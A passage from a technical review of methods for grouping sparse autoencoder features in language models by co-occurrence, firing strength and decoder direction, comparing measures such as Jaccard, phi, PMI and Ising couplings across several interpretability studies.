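| Jaccard | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Dice | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Overlap | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| $P(j \mid i)$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| $P(i \mid j)$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Phi | 0.49 | 0 | 0.10 |
| PMI | 3.9 | 0 | 0.7 |

Jaccard gives the rare pair and the common pair the same score, even though the rare pair shares 50 times as many blocks as expected by chance and the common pair shares no more than expected. Dice, overlap and conditional probability have the same problem.

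Simple matching does separate them, but only because blocks where neither feature fires dominate the score, just as pairs of items that both groupings keep apart dominate the uncorrected Rand index. Two unrelated features that each fire in 100 blocks would score 0.98, almost as high as the rare pair.

The nested pair gets the highest possible overlap and nearly the lowest Jaccard score. Jaccard cannot exceed the ratio of the two firing counts, which is 0.02 here. Phi also has a ceiling. If the features fire in shares $p_i < p_j$ of the blocks, its largest possible value is

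$$\phi_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{p_i\,(1-p_j)}{p_j\,(1-p_i)}} .$$

For the nested pair this gives 0.10, so the two features are already as strongly associated as their firing rates allow.

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, describes two SAEs trained differently on the same model. One had a feature for the word "flash" in the general sense of something sudden, and the other had a feature for the Adobe Flash software. Phi between the two features was only 0.173, which Levinson attributes to the rarity of the software sense. If the software feature fired only when the general one did, this value would mean that it fired about 3% as often. Yet of all the features examined in that model, the software feature was the easiest for a language model to describe accurately. Changes in firing rates can by themselves change phi, except between unrelated features, where it stays at zero, though Levinson argues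 that they never can.

Phi is even less informative about features that rarely or never fire together. If two features each fire in a share $p$ of the blocks and never fire together, phi is $-p/(1-p)$. For features that fire in one block out of a hundred, that is about $-0.01$, which is hard to distinguish from the value of 0 for independent features. In Levinson's SAE for GPT-2 large, which had 20,480 features, phi was negative for about 76% of all pairs, but the median was $-0.0005$. The highest values were around 0.13, so linking pairs with a phi above 0.5 would have produced no links.

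Levinson attributes the many negative values to the limit on how many features can fire, but this effect seems too small to explain them. If exactly the same number of features fired on every token and all had equal rates, phi would average $-1/20{,}479$, or about $-0.00005$, a tenth of the observed median. More likely, the two features in most pairs respond to different kinds of text, while a minority of related pairs raises the average to slightly above zero.

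Overlap and PMI can be high for very rare features on the evidence of a single block. A feature that fires in only one block has an overlap of 1 with every other feature that fires there. Two features that each fire once, in the same block, have a PMI of $\ln 10{,}000 \approx 9.2$, far above the 3.9 of the rare pair, which shares 50 blocks. Researchers who use PMI therefore usually set a minimum count.

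The best measure depends on what the groups are for. Two copies of one feature should fire in the same places, so Jaccard is a reasonable test for duplicates. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies? (2026)* flags features as possibly redundant if their Jaccard score with the closest sibling in a hierarchy exceeds 0.5. In one type of SAE, about 1,700 features from the vision model CLIP and 700 from another, DINO, exceeded this threshold. A score above 0.5 is only possible if neither feature fires more than twice as often as the other, and two equally common unrelated features would reach 0.5 only if each fired on at least two thirds of the inputs. To find general and specific features, a researcher needs both conditional probabilities, because a large difference between them marks a nested pair.

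A low Jaccard score is harder to interpret, because a feature can score low just by being rare. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls a feature new if its Jaccard score with every feature of an ordinary SAE is below 0.1. To measure the effect of rarity, the paper draws 20 random sets of firings for each feature, each the same size as the real set. The random sets often fell below 0.1 too, so rarity accounted for some of the apparent novelty. The real features still overlapped with the ordinary SAE's features more than the random sets did. Random sets matched for firing rate are a suitable null baseline for any of the measures above.

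### Using firing strengths

A yes-or-no record ignores how strongly each feature fires. The *Pearson correlation* uses the strengths themselves:

$$r_{ij} = \frac{E[f_i f_j] - E[f_i]\,E[f_j]}{\mathrm{sd}(f_i)\,\mathrm{sd}(f_j)} .$$

Phi is the same formula applied to records of zeros and ones. Suvorikova and colleagues use a version that does not subtract the means,

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{E[f_i f_j]}{\sqrt{E[f_i^2]\,E[f_j^2]}} ,$$

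which is never negative because strengths are never negative. On yes-or-no records it gives 0.50 for both the rare pair and the common pair, so leaving out the means brings back the problem with common features. For rare features the difference is small, since their means are close to zero.

Pearson correlation over all tokens can also be misleading. Suppose two features fire on the same 1% of tokens, and their strengths there always add up to 10, with every split equally likely. Phi is 1, and the correlation between their strengths on those tokens is $-1$. Over all tokens, however, Pearson correlation is about 0.50 because both strengths are zero on the other 99%. Detecting the trade-off requires computing the correlation on only the tokens where both features fire.

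### The firing threshold

Many SAE features fire weakly on text that has little to do with their apparent meaning, so researchers often ignore activations below some threshold. Li and colleagues, for example, counted a feature as firing only if its activation exceeded 1.

The threshold can determine whether a pair looks related. Suppose each feature of the rare pair also fires weakly in 1,000 other blocks chosen at random. If the threshold excludes these weak firings, Jaccard is 0.33 and phi is 0.49. If every nonzero strength counts as firing, Jaccard falls to 0.08 and phi to 0.04.

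A high threshold can also remove real associations. When a token is ambiguous between two meanings, the features for both may fire at moderate strength, and a high threshold would discard those cases. A single threshold also affects features unequally if some typically fire at a strength of 2 and others at 50.

In some SAEs, whether a feature fires on a token depends on the other tokens in the batch. Levinson, for example, used BatchTopK, a rule that keeps the strongest firings across the whole batch. To get reproducible counts, Levinson gave each feature its own fixed threshold, chosen on 5 million tokens so that the feature fired about as often as it had under BatchTopK.

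### The window

Two features co-occur when both fire within the same *window* of text, which may be a single token, a block of tokens or a whole document.

Features for "Monday" and "Tuesday" do not fire on the same token, but timetables and news reports often mention both days. Suppose each feature fires on 256 tokens in a sample of 2.56 million. Phi over tokens is then about $-0.0001$. If the same sample is split into 10,000 blocks of 256 tokens, each feature might fire in 200 blocks, 80 of which contain both. Phi over blocks is then 0.39, so the same firings give a negative association over tokens and a positive one over blocks.

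A wider window also makes every feature more common. A feature that fires on 1% of tokens, independently of position, fires in 92% of 256-token blocks. Two such features that are unrelated have an expected Jaccard score of about 0.005 over tokens and 0.86 over blocks, while their expected phi is zero in both cases.

The common pair is more realistic than it may seem. In the Gemma-2-2b SAE that Li and colleagues studied, about 41 of 16,000 features were active on a typical token. A feature with the average rate would fire in nearly half of all 256-token blocks if its firings were spread evenly. The true figure is lower because real firings are bunched together and the threshold of 1 removes some of them.

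Li and colleagues chose blocks of this size because they wanted to find features that fire in the same document rather than on the same token. They used up to four blocks from each of 50,000 documents and computed simple matching, Jaccard, Dice, overlap and phi from the same counts. They found a group of features for code and mathematics with all five measures, so this broad division does not depend on the choice of measure. Features that co-occur in a block mostly share a topic, so only counts over tokens can be used to identify which decoder directions the SAE adds together to reconstruct a single activation.

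### Clusters of features that fire on the same token

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom, in work from a 2024 research programme, looked for groups of features that fire on the same token. They used seven SAEs of different sizes for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 49,152 features, along with SAEs for other layers and for Gemma-2-2b. Their method has four steps:

1. Run about 2 million tokens through the model and count a feature as active if its strength exceeds 1.5.
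2. Count how often each pair is active on the same token and convert the count to a Jaccard score.
3. Build a graph with these scores as edge weights, and raise the cut-off for edges until the largest connected group has at most 200 features.
4. Treat every remaining connected group of two or more features as a cluster.

In Gemma, many features fired together on the marker that opens each text. These joint firings pushed the cut-off very high, so Clarke and colleagues excluded such markers.

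If two features fire independently, their joint firing rate equals the product of their individual rates. Many pairs fired together much less often than this, and some more often. Only a small fraction of features were in clusters. As SAE size increased, clusters became smaller, and the share of features in them fell before levelling off.

Clarke and colleagues conclude that most features are independent, but a feature outside every cluster is not necessarily independent. The nested pair has a Jaccard score of 0.02, so a high cut-off would separate its features even though one never fires without the other. The method also sets a new cut-off for each SAE, which makes cluster sizes hard to compare across SAEs. The comparison with chance does not use the cut-off, and it also showed fewer pairs with unusually high joint firing in larger SAEs.

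One cluster in layer 0 of GPT-2 small had eight features. Seven each fired on one day of the week, and the eighth connected them. On its own, the eighth looked like another "Tuesday" feature, but in combination with the others it marked day names without a leading space. For example, the token "Friday" without a leading space activated both it and the Friday feature. The days formed a ring in the correct order, much like the one Engels and colleagues found using decoder directions. The Monday and Tuesday features were in the same cluster only because both fired with the eighth. A pairwise score cannot detect such indirect links, which is one motivation for Ising couplings, covered in the next section.

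The months formed a similar cluster, but without May, whose feature had no links to other features. A cluster for number words in Gemma contained features for "two", "three" and so on, but not "one". So a co-occurrence cluster can be easy to interpret and still leave out an obvious member.

Clarke and colleagues found that one of two common reasons features fire together is composition, where a combination of features has its own meaning. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, one cluster fired on the word "of" in phrases such as "some of" and "all of". The features for these two phrases both fired on "many of" and "almost all of", but the "some of" feature was stronger for "many of" and the "all of" feature was stronger for "almost all of". Counting only whether features fired together was enough to find the cluster, but distinguishing "many of" from "almost all of" required the activation strengths.

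Features can also co-occur because a word is ambiguous. One cluster in GPT-2 small had features for different uses of "how", as in "How did you guys meet?" and "how difficult this issue is". Several fired at once on phrases such as "how I train you", which could begin a question or belong to a statement. Clarke and colleagues suggest that these mixtures might measure the model's uncertainty about a word's meaning. They did not test this by changing the activations, so the mixture could simply mean that the activation lies between two decoder directions.

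These examples were found by looking for clusters that made sense, and the clusters in Gemma were generally harder to interpret than those in GPT-2. Some of the examples may also depend on the SAE. Another SAE for the same Gemma layer, with about 22 active features per token instead of 80, had a similar cluster for "of", but its categories were more clearly separated and fewer features had to combine to express a quantity.

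### Feature families

O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used conditional probability to look for general and specific features. Their SAEs took *embeddings* as input, single vectors that each represent a whole text, rather than the activations of individual tokens. The texts were the abstracts of 272,000 astrophysics papers and 153,000 computer science papers, so two features co-occurred if they fired on the same abstract.

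One method groups features into *feature families* based on how often they fire together. It keeps only features that a language model could describe accurately. For each pair, it divides the number of joint firings by the firing count of one feature and discards values below 0.1. It then builds a maximum spanning tree, which connects features through the strongest links without forming loops. Each link points from the more frequent feature to the less frequent one, so a family consists of a general parent and the more specific features below it. The method repeats this procedure three times, removing the parents after each round to reveal smaller families.

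Conditional probability suits this purpose, since it can be 1 for a nested pair whose Jaccard similarity is 0.02. But it needs a baseline, because $P(j \mid i)$ equals the firing rate of $j$ when the two features are unrelated. The average feature in these SAEs fired on 0.5% to 0.7% of abstracts, far below the 0.1 cut-off. A feature that fired on more than 10% of abstracts, however, would typically pass the cut-off with every other feature, related or not.

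The typical family had five to seven features. O'Neill and colleagues report that in astrophysics, children fired with their parent about 7 to 12 times as often as with each other. In computer science, the ratio was between 1.2 and 3.5. They take this as evidence of a hierarchy, but the method makes the more frequent feature the parent. Even if all the features fired independently, a parent that fires ten times as often as its children would fire with each child ten times as often as the children fire with each other.

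The readability test is more convincing. GPT-4o wrote one description for each family and used it to predict which abstracts would activate the family. The typical F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 0.73 and 0.86. Between 23% and 41% of the features belonged to a family that passed a stricter version of this test.

Using activation strengths instead of counts could change the result considerably. O'Neill and colleagues found that in the smallest computer science SAE, features within a family fired together about eight times as often as features from different families. When they multiplied the activation strengths instead, the ratio fell to 0.9. A few very strong features outside the families might explain this. In astrophysics, the two ratios were much closer.

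### How many tokens are enough

Suppose two features each fire once in 10,000 tokens. If they are independent, they fire together once in 100 million tokens. The number of such rare joint firings approximately follows a Poisson distribution, so an estimate based on $k$ of them has a relative standard error of about $1/\sqrt{k}$. Reducing this error to 10% requires about 100 joint firings.

| Goal | Tokens needed |
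| --- | --- |
| Estimate the joint rate to within 10% if half of each feature's firings are shared | 2 million |
| Show that they fire together less often than chance, if they never do | 300 million |
| Estimate the joint rate to within 10% if they are independent | 10 billion |

The middle row uses the rule that if an event never occurs in $N$ trials, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about $3/N$. A modest sample is therefore enough to find strongly related rare features, but far too small to show that two rare features co-occur less often than chance.

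In a sample the size of Clarke and colleagues', each of these features would fire about 205 times. If two features fired independently, their expected number of joint firings would be only 0.02, so most unrelated pairs would have none. A pair that shared one token by accident would have a PMI of 3.9, the same as the rare pair with 50 shared blocks. In a dictionary of 16,384 such features, about 2.7 million pairs would have at least one accidental joint firing. The Jaccard scores of these pairs would be only about 0.002, so Jaccard is much safer than PMI when counts are this small.

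For unrelated features, phi has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{N}$ over $N$ blocks, whatever their firing rates. With 10,000 blocks, this is about 0.01, so the nested pair's phi of 0.10 is ten standard deviations above chance. The firing rates keep phi small even though the evidence of an association is strong.

Sampling noise in phi matters when effects are small. Levinson tested a training penalty that lowered the average absolute value of phi in GPT-2 large by 0.00017. Over the 35 million tokens used, the phi of a single unrelated pair of features has a standard deviation of about 0.00017 from chance alone. Over the 5 million tokens used for an SAE on Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation rises to 0.00045, and Levinson describes that comparison as underpowered. Averaging over millions of pairs does not remove this noise, because chance deviations in either direction increase the absolute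 value.

All these numbers rest on the assumption that tokens or blocks are independent. But a feature that fires once in a document often fires there again, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of tokens or blocks. A simple check is to resample whole documents and see how much the scores change.

### When features co-occur too often to be found

Co-occurrence affects which features an SAE learns. In the extreme case, a model always uses two directions $v_1$ and $v_2$ together and in equal amounts. The activations then contain only multiples of $v_1 + v_2$, so no method could recover the separate directions from them.

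Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) studied how much features can co-occur and still be recovered from activations in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*. They assume that each activation is a sum of a few directions from $n$ true features, and they measure co-occurrence by the largest conditional probability $P(j \mid i)$ over all pairs of features. They prove that if this maximum is well below $1/\sqrt{n}$ and several other conditions hold, the data determine the true directions almost exactly. Under further conditions, they prove that their training method finds these directions.

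In a test on synthetic data with 256 features in 48 dimensions, the share of features recovered dropped sharply as the largest conditional probability approached the limit of $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.0625 for $n = 256$.

Real features probably exceed the limit often. With 16,384 true features, the limit would be about 0.008, while $P(j \mid i)$ for the rare pair is 0.5. Even a feature that occurs independently of the others would exceed the limit if it were present on more than 0.8% of tokens. However, the theorem gives conditions under which recovery succeeds and does not prove that recovery fails when they are not met. The condition also applies to the worst pair, so one violation need not prevent an SAE from learning the other features. The experiment used random directions and Chen and colleagues' training method, so the drop may come at a different point in ordinary SAEs.

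If two perpendicular features often occur together with equal strength, an SAE can also learn a third feature that points halfway between them and replaces both. This lowers the total strength and the number of active features, so a training penalty on either one favours it. The two original features would then stop firing on tokens that contain the combination, and their measured co-occurrence would fall to zero.

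Clarke and colleagues propose a similar explanation for why clusters shrink in larger SAEs. A small SAE may have one feature for "red" and another for "circle", while a larger one may have room for a single "red circle" feature. The concepts could still occur together just as often in the model, but in the larger SAE this would no longer appear as separate features firing together.

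## Where direction and co-occurrence disagree

Grouping SAE features by decoder direction can give different clusters from grouping them by co-occurrence. The definition of an SAE does not require the two groupings to agree, so only measurements on trained SAEs can show how closely they match. Two studies seem to give opposite answers. One found that features that fire in the same stretch of text also tend to point in similar directions, while the other found that decoder cosine similarity could not pick out the features of a single concept.

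### Two small proofs

Suvorikova and colleagues use two small examples to prove that similarity in direction and similarity in co-occurrence do not constrain each other. They measure co-occurrence with $\rho$, the uncentred correlation of strengths from the previous section, which is 1 for features that fire in exact proportion.

Two features can have the same direction without ever firing together. In one example, every activation is a nonnegative multiple of a single unit vector, $x = z\,g$ with $z \ge 0$. One feature fires when $z$ is at most 2 and another when $z$ is above 2, each with strength $z$. Both have the decoder direction $g$, so their cosine is 1, but $\rho$ is 0.

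The paper's example of the reverse case is $x = z\,(g_1 + g_2)$, with $g_1$ and $g_2$ perpendicular. Two features both fire with strength $z$, one in direction $g_1$ and the other in $g_2$, so the cosine between their directions is 0 and $\rho$ is 1.

These examples choose the strengths freely, and an ordinary ReLU encoder could not produce the first one. Along a single line, such an encoder's output can only rise or only fall as $z$ grows, while the first feature has to rise to 2 and then drop to zero. A second direction in the activations removes this obstacle. Suppose English tokens have activations $z\,g$ and French tokens have $z\,g + c\,l$, where $l$ is a unit vector perpendicular to $g$ and $c$ is larger than any $z$. Three features then reconstruct everything exactly:

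$$f_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(g\cdot x - l\cdot x), \qquad f_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(g\cdot x + l\cdot x - c), \qquad f_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(l\cdot x),$$

with decoder directions $g$, $g$ and $l$. On English text $f_1 = z$ and $f_2 = 0$, and on French text the two swap.

An encoder can easily produce the reverse case, but training for sparsity would tend to replace the two features with one that points halfway between them, as in the previous section.

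### Absorption reverses the two measures

A more realistic source of disagreement is *absorption*, in which a general feature stops firing on some inputs it applies to and a more specific feature represents it there instead. Suvorikova and colleagues analyse a simple model of this. For example, an SAE might have one feature for place names and a perpendicular one for Paris, and both fire equally strongly on the word "Paris". Another SAE might produce the same reconstruction by switching the place-name feature off on "Paris" and giving its Paris feature a direction halfway between the original two. If "Paris" accounts for a quarter of the original place-name feature's total squared strength, the similarities between the two features are as follows.

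| | Cosine | $\rho$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate features | 0 | 0.50 |
| After absorption | 0.71 | 0 |

Training for sparsity also favours absorption, because fewer features are active on "Paris" if the Paris feature fires without the general place feature. Such pairs would have a high cosine similarity but not fire together on the same token. They could still co-occur within a window of 256 tokens, since a text that mentions Paris often mentions other places too.

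Reconstruction does place one joint limit on the two measures. With unit decoder directions, the average squared length of the summed contributions is

$$\sum_j E[f_j^2] + 2\sum_{j<k} E[f_j f_k]\,(d_j \cdot d_k) .$$

If reconstruction is exact, this sum equals the average squared length of the activations after subtracting the decoder bias. Each pair's contribution depends only on the product of its joint firing and its cosine, so it is zero if either is zero. In the Paris example, the product is zero in both SAEs because the joint firing is zero in one and the cosine is zero in the other.

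### Similarity of effect on the output

If direction and firing disagree, a researcher might ask what the features do to the model's output. Let $F$ be the function that the later layers compute, from the activation to the model's scores for the next token. Removing feature $j$ changes those scores by

$$e_j(x) = F\big(x - f_j(x)\,d_j\big) - F(x) .$$

Suvorikova and colleagues define *causal similarity* as the average inner product of $e_j$ and $e_k$ over inputs, divided by the square root of $E\|e_j\|^2\,E\|e_k\|^2$. If $F$ is linear, apart from a constant, with matrix $J$, this splits into two factors:

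$$s_{\text{causal}}(j,k) = \rho_{jk}\,\cos(J d_j,\, J d_k) .$$

The second factor compares directions after the later layers have transformed them, which can change their angle completely. Perpendicular decoder directions can have the same effect. Nearly parallel ones can have opposite effects, if they share a large component that the later layers ignore and differ in a small one that the layers use. With

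$$d_j \propto u + 0.1\,v, \qquad d_k \propto u - 0.1\,v, \qquad J u = 0,$$

where $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular unit vectors and $Jv$ is not zero, the decoder cosine is 0.98 and the cosine of the effects is −1.

Because the second factor lies between −1 and 1, causal similarity is never larger in magnitude than $\rho$. The English and French features above therefore score 0, even though they change the output in the same way when they fire. The second factor alone is a better measure for grouping features by their effects, regardless of when they fire. For the final activation, this factor is close to the inner product that Park and colleagues derived from the output vocabulary, except that theirs also subtracts the average over tokens.

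In earlier layers $F$ is not linear. Suvorikova and colleagues bound the error of a linear estimate, and the bound is small only if the features' contributions are small. They also give an example that shows why it is not enough to look at $F$ near the activation. For $F(z) = z + Kz^3$ at $z = 0$, the slope is 1 and the curvature is 0. The linear estimate of the change from removing a feature of strength 1 is −1, but the true change is $-1 - K$, which is −11 for $K = 10$. For strong features it is safer to remove each one and rerun the later layers.

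This measure could help settle disagreements between the other two, but the experiments compare separately trained SAEs, mainly by co-occurrence. They do not test whether causal similarity in a real model matches similarity in direction or co-occurrence more closely.

### Agreement between topics and directions

The main evidence that direction and co-occurrence agree is the AMI between two groupings of features that Li and colleagues made with spectral clustering, one from co-occurrence and one from decoder cosines. They also trained a linear classifier on 80% of the features to predict a feature's co-occurrence group from its decoder direction, and tested it on the rest. Of the five co-occurrence measures they tried, phi matched the directions best on both tests.

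The AMI was 954 standard deviations above its value under shuffled labels. The classifier's accuracy was 74 standard deviations higher with the real decoder directions than with random ones. Li and colleagues show the AMI and accuracy values only in plots, so the strength of the agreement is harder to judge than its significance.

A rough conversion is possible for the AMI. If two unrelated groupings each divide $N$ features into $k$ equal groups, their mutual information has a standard deviation of about $(k-1)/(\sqrt{2}\,N)$. With 16,384 features, 954 standard deviations correspond to these values:

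| Number of groups | Approximate AMI |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.16 |

With two equal groups, an AMI of 0.06 means that about 64% of features fall in matching groups, compared with 50% by chance. Real groups are uneven, which changes these numbers somewhat. If the 954 is for a division into a few groups, the agreement is certain but weak.

The 74 standard deviations are harder to convert because the spread of the random classifiers depends on how uneven the groups are. The classifier could also be quite accurate while the AMI is low, because it needs only a few directions that separate the groups, whereas clustering by cosine uses every direction, including the uninformative ones.

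Part of the agreement between direction and co-occurrence could come from how often features fire. Co-occurrence measures depend on firing rates, and directions may too. In another SAE for the same layer, Li and colleagues sorted the features by frequency and found that the last third lay closer to the leading principal components of the activations. Shuffling the labels and using random directions both destroy any such link, so these baselines cannot show whether frequency explains some of the agreement. Shuffling the labels only among features with similar firing rates would test this.

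Li and colleagues also found that pairs of individual features with a high decoder cosine had a higher phi than random pairs, and that the difference was larger in layer 12 than in layer 0. This may be because many features in the earliest layer respond to single tokens. Features for two spellings of a word could have similar directions there without the spellings appearing in the same documents.

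### Three ways to cover a curved concept

The study that found disagreement, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026), looked at much smaller groups. It studied concepts whose values lie along a low-dimensional shape, such as the circle of weekdays, and describes three ways an SAE can represent such a shape. To tell them apart, it uses a *coupling* between each pair of features. Given the activations of all the other features, the coupling is positive if the two tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other.

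| | Which features fire | Couplings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capture | The same small group at every point, with varying strengths | Positive |
| Tiling | A different feature, or very few, for each region | Negative |
| Dilution | Several at each point, with a set that changes gradually | Mixed |

Bhalla and colleagues also use "tiling" more broadly, to include dilution, and call the strict form "shattering". They classify a group by its size and the average sign of its couplings, which is near $+1$ for capture and near $-1$ for strict tiling.

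Decoder cosine is a poor way to identify captured groups. The paper's theorem on capture requires that no two features in the dictionary have a cosine above $1/(2k-1)$ in absolute value, where $k$ is the number of dimensions the shape spans. For any shape that spans at least two dimensions, that limit is at most 1/3. So whenever the theorem applies to such a shape, a method that links features with a cosine above 0.5, as Engels and colleagues did for Mistral-7B, would find no groups.

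The three categories do not cover every case. Four features at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° can represent a circle. Neighbouring features often fire together and opposite features never do, so four of the six couplings are positive and two are negative. The average sign is 0.33, which suggests dilution, but dilution is supposed to involve many more features than dimensions, and here there are four features in two dimensions. Two features cannot capture the whole circle, because strengths cannot be negative and two perpendicular features reach only a quarter of it.

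Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five types on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and found mostly dilution. Reconstructing a concept took many more features than the number of dimensions it spans. For the concept of calendar years, most of the SAEs had some features for the last digit, which fired every ten years, and others for the decade. A "7" feature and a "1980s" feature would both fire on 1987, while the "7" and "8" features would exclude each other, so this group should have both positive and negative couplings.

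### The Ising model

Bhalla and colleagues convert each feature's firing record into a sequence of +1s and −1s, then fit an *Ising model* to these sequences. The model's couplings describe direct dependencies between features.

**Firing.** For each activation, set $s_i = +1$ if feature $i$ fires and $s_i = -1$ if it does not. The model gives every combination of firings a probability:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big) .$$

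**Fields.** The field $h_i$ sets how often feature $i$ would fire without couplings. For a feature that fires on 1% of tokens, that gives $h_i = -2.3$. A feature that fires almost everywhere has a large positive field, which is enough, without couplings, to explain why it co-occurs with everything.

**Couplings.** The model implies that, given all the other features,

$$P(s_i = +1 \mid \text{rest}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-2h_i - 2\sum_{j \ne i} J_{ij} s_j\big)} .$$

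When feature $j$ switches from silent to firing, the log odds of feature $i$ rise by $4J_{ij}$. If there are only two features, the coupling can be read from the table of joint firing:

$$J_{ij} = \tfrac14 \ln \frac{n_{11}\,n_{00}}{n_{10}\,n_{01}} .$$

Of the three pairs in the previous section, the rare pair has a coupling of 1.32 and the common pair has a coupling of 0. The nested pair's coupling is infinite because its specific feature never fires without the general one. Unlike phi, the coupling has no ceiling that depends on firing rates.

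With three or more features, the Ising model's couplings separate direct from indirect dependence. Suppose features for Monday and Tuesday each have a coupling of 1 with a third feature and none with each other, and all fields are zero. Each day feature then has a correlation of 0.76 with the third feature, and the two day features have a correlation of $0.76^2 = 0.58$ with each other. A pairwise measure would connect all three features, but the Ising model gives the two days a coupling of zero. This resembles the weekday cluster that Clarke and colleagues found, where the Monday and Tuesday features were linked only through an eighth feature.

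Conditioning can also reveal mutual exclusion with much less text. Suppose one token in 1,000 names a weekday, evenly divided among seven features that never fire together. If two of these features were independent, they would fire together about once in 49 million tokens, so it would take roughly 150 million tokens to show that they exclude each other. But if a general weekday feature fires on exactly these tokens, we can compare the seven features on those tokens alone. Two independent features would then fire together on about one weekday token in 49, so about 150,000 tokens of text are enough.

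### Fitting the model and finding groups

Computing the exact probability of a combination requires a sum over all $2^{32{,}768}$ possible combinations of the 32,768 features. Bhalla and colleagues instead maximise the *pseudo-likelihood*, the product of the conditional probabilities above. This amounts to predicting each feature from all the others with logistic regression, while requiring $J_{ij} = J_{ji}$. They add a penalty that keeps most couplings small or zero, and choose its size with a criterion that balances fit against the number of couplings.

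To find groups, they build an affinity graph with edge weights $|J_{ij}|$ and apply Louvain community detection, which looks for densely connected parts of the graph. The absolute value matters because features that exclude each other may cover different parts of the same concept. Finally, they apply PCA to the strengths of each group's features and look for a sharp drop in variance after the first few components, which suggests a low-dimensional shape.

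The couplings exclude only those indirect links that run through other features in the model. If a topic makes two features fire together and no feature represents that topic, the coupling between the two will still be positive. Fitting the model to only some of the features causes a similar problem, but it may be necessary because 32,768 features have about 537 million couplings.

The SAE's selection rule can also create couplings. With TopK, exactly $K$ features normally fire on each token, so the number of other features firing determines whether a given feature fires. Equal negative couplings between all pairs would reproduce this rule without reflecting any relationship between concepts. The penalty discourages this solution because every coupling in it is nonzero. But the theorem that a zero coupling means conditional independence assumes that every combination of firings is possible,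 which is not true under TopK.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses a simpler score that also counts both kinds of dependence. It divides the mutual information between two binary firing records by the geometric mean of their entropies, then keeps the top 1% of pairs. Leiden community detection, which is closely related to Louvain, then produces 814 groups of at least four features.

Mutual information is positive both for features that fire together and for features that avoid each other, but for rare features it is much higher when they fire together. The rare pair, which shares half its firings, scores 0.31, while two equally rare features that never fire together score 0.002. A cut-off at the top 1% will therefore mostly keep features that fire together, and will probably miss groups that tile a concept. Mutual information also cannot distinguish direct from indirect links.

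### A test on nine features

Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures on three concepts: colours, days and temperature. They used labelled prompts to choose three features for each concept. For every pair of these nine features, they computed decoder cosine, conditional probability of firing, Pearson correlation of strengths, PMI and Ising couplings. A successful measure should give high scores to the nine pairs within a concept and low scores to the 27 pairs across concepts.

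Ising couplings and conditional probability separated the concepts most clearly, while cosine and Pearson correlation did not recover them. Bhalla and colleagues did not say whether PMI succeeded. They judged success by looking at the five matrices of scores and did not report a numerical measure of separation.

The result is unlikely to be due to chance. There are 280 ways to divide nine features into three groups of three, so a random grouping would be exactly right less than 1% of the time. The larger concern is that the test covered only three concepts, so the result may not hold for others. It also does not favour the Ising model over conditional probability, which did about as well and needs only simple counts.

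The choice of features may also have put cosine at a disadvantage. Elsewhere in the paper, Bhalla and colleagues choose a concept's features one at a time, each time taking the decoder direction that explains the most variance left over from earlier choices. If they chose the nine features this way, they would have avoided similar directions, because a direction with a cosine of 0.9 to one already chosen has only 19% of its squared length left to contribute.

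An ideal ring of seven weekday features, spaced 51° apart, shows the effect. After choosing Monday, this procedure would skip Tuesday and choose Wednesday or Saturday, at an angle of 103° and a cosine of −0.22. The two chosen features would explain nearly all the variance in the plane, so the third might mostly reflect something else. Engels and colleagues recovered the weekdays from decoder cosines in GPT-2 and Mistral-7B, but their method followed links between neighbours around the ring, and three features chosen to be far apart lack those links.

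The failure of Pearson correlation is harder to explain, since it also measures joint firing. Unlike conditional probability, it depends on how strongly the features fire, so a few very strong firings outside the concept could hide the relationship. The result would also depend on which texts Bhalla and colleagues used. On text about one concept, a feature for one value may fire more strongly when a feature for another fires more weakly, which would make their correlation negative even if they often fire together.

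### Groups recovered without labels

Bhalla and colleagues also tested the Ising method on artificial data where they knew the right answer. They generated 48 shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, and made each activation by adding four of them together. They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 features to reconstruct the sums. The couplings separated the shapes most clearly when about 8 to 16 features could fire at once. When fewer could fire, features each represented several shapes, and when more could, the features for one shape split into several groups.

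This test is easier than real text because its features fire far more often than features for weekdays or colours do in text. Each shape appeared in one sample out of twelve, so a feature covering a fifth of a shape would fire on about 1.7% of samples. If two such features were independent, they would fire together about 280 times in a million samples, so it would be obvious if they never did.

On an SAE for Llama-3.1-8B, the method found groups for temperature, colours and political bias without using labels. Bhalla and colleagues had labelled data for nine concepts, including these three, but do not report a success rate over all nine. The method also found an unexpected group related to measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. That group could be a useful hypothesis, but someone would have to test it on new text or by changing the activations.

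Bhalla and colleagues call recovery from a trained SAE "possible but unreliable". Features that respond to parts of several concepts blur the couplings, and the quality of the groups is limited by how the SAE has divided the concept. Their theory suggests that the problem is serious, because they expect clear communities under capture and strict tiling but not under dilution, and they found dilution in real SAEs. Goodfire, the company where many of the researchers are based, says in its account of the work, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, that grouping SAE features after training is probably not the most efficient approach and that new architectures are in development.

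### Whether the two studies conflict

The two studies measured different things.

| | Li and colleagues | Bhalla and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Gemma-2-2b, layer 12 | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 19 |
| Window | 256 tokens | One activation |
| Features compared | About 16,000 | 9 |
| Kind of group | Broad topics | Single concepts |
| Evidence | AMI and a classifier | Inspection of score matrices |

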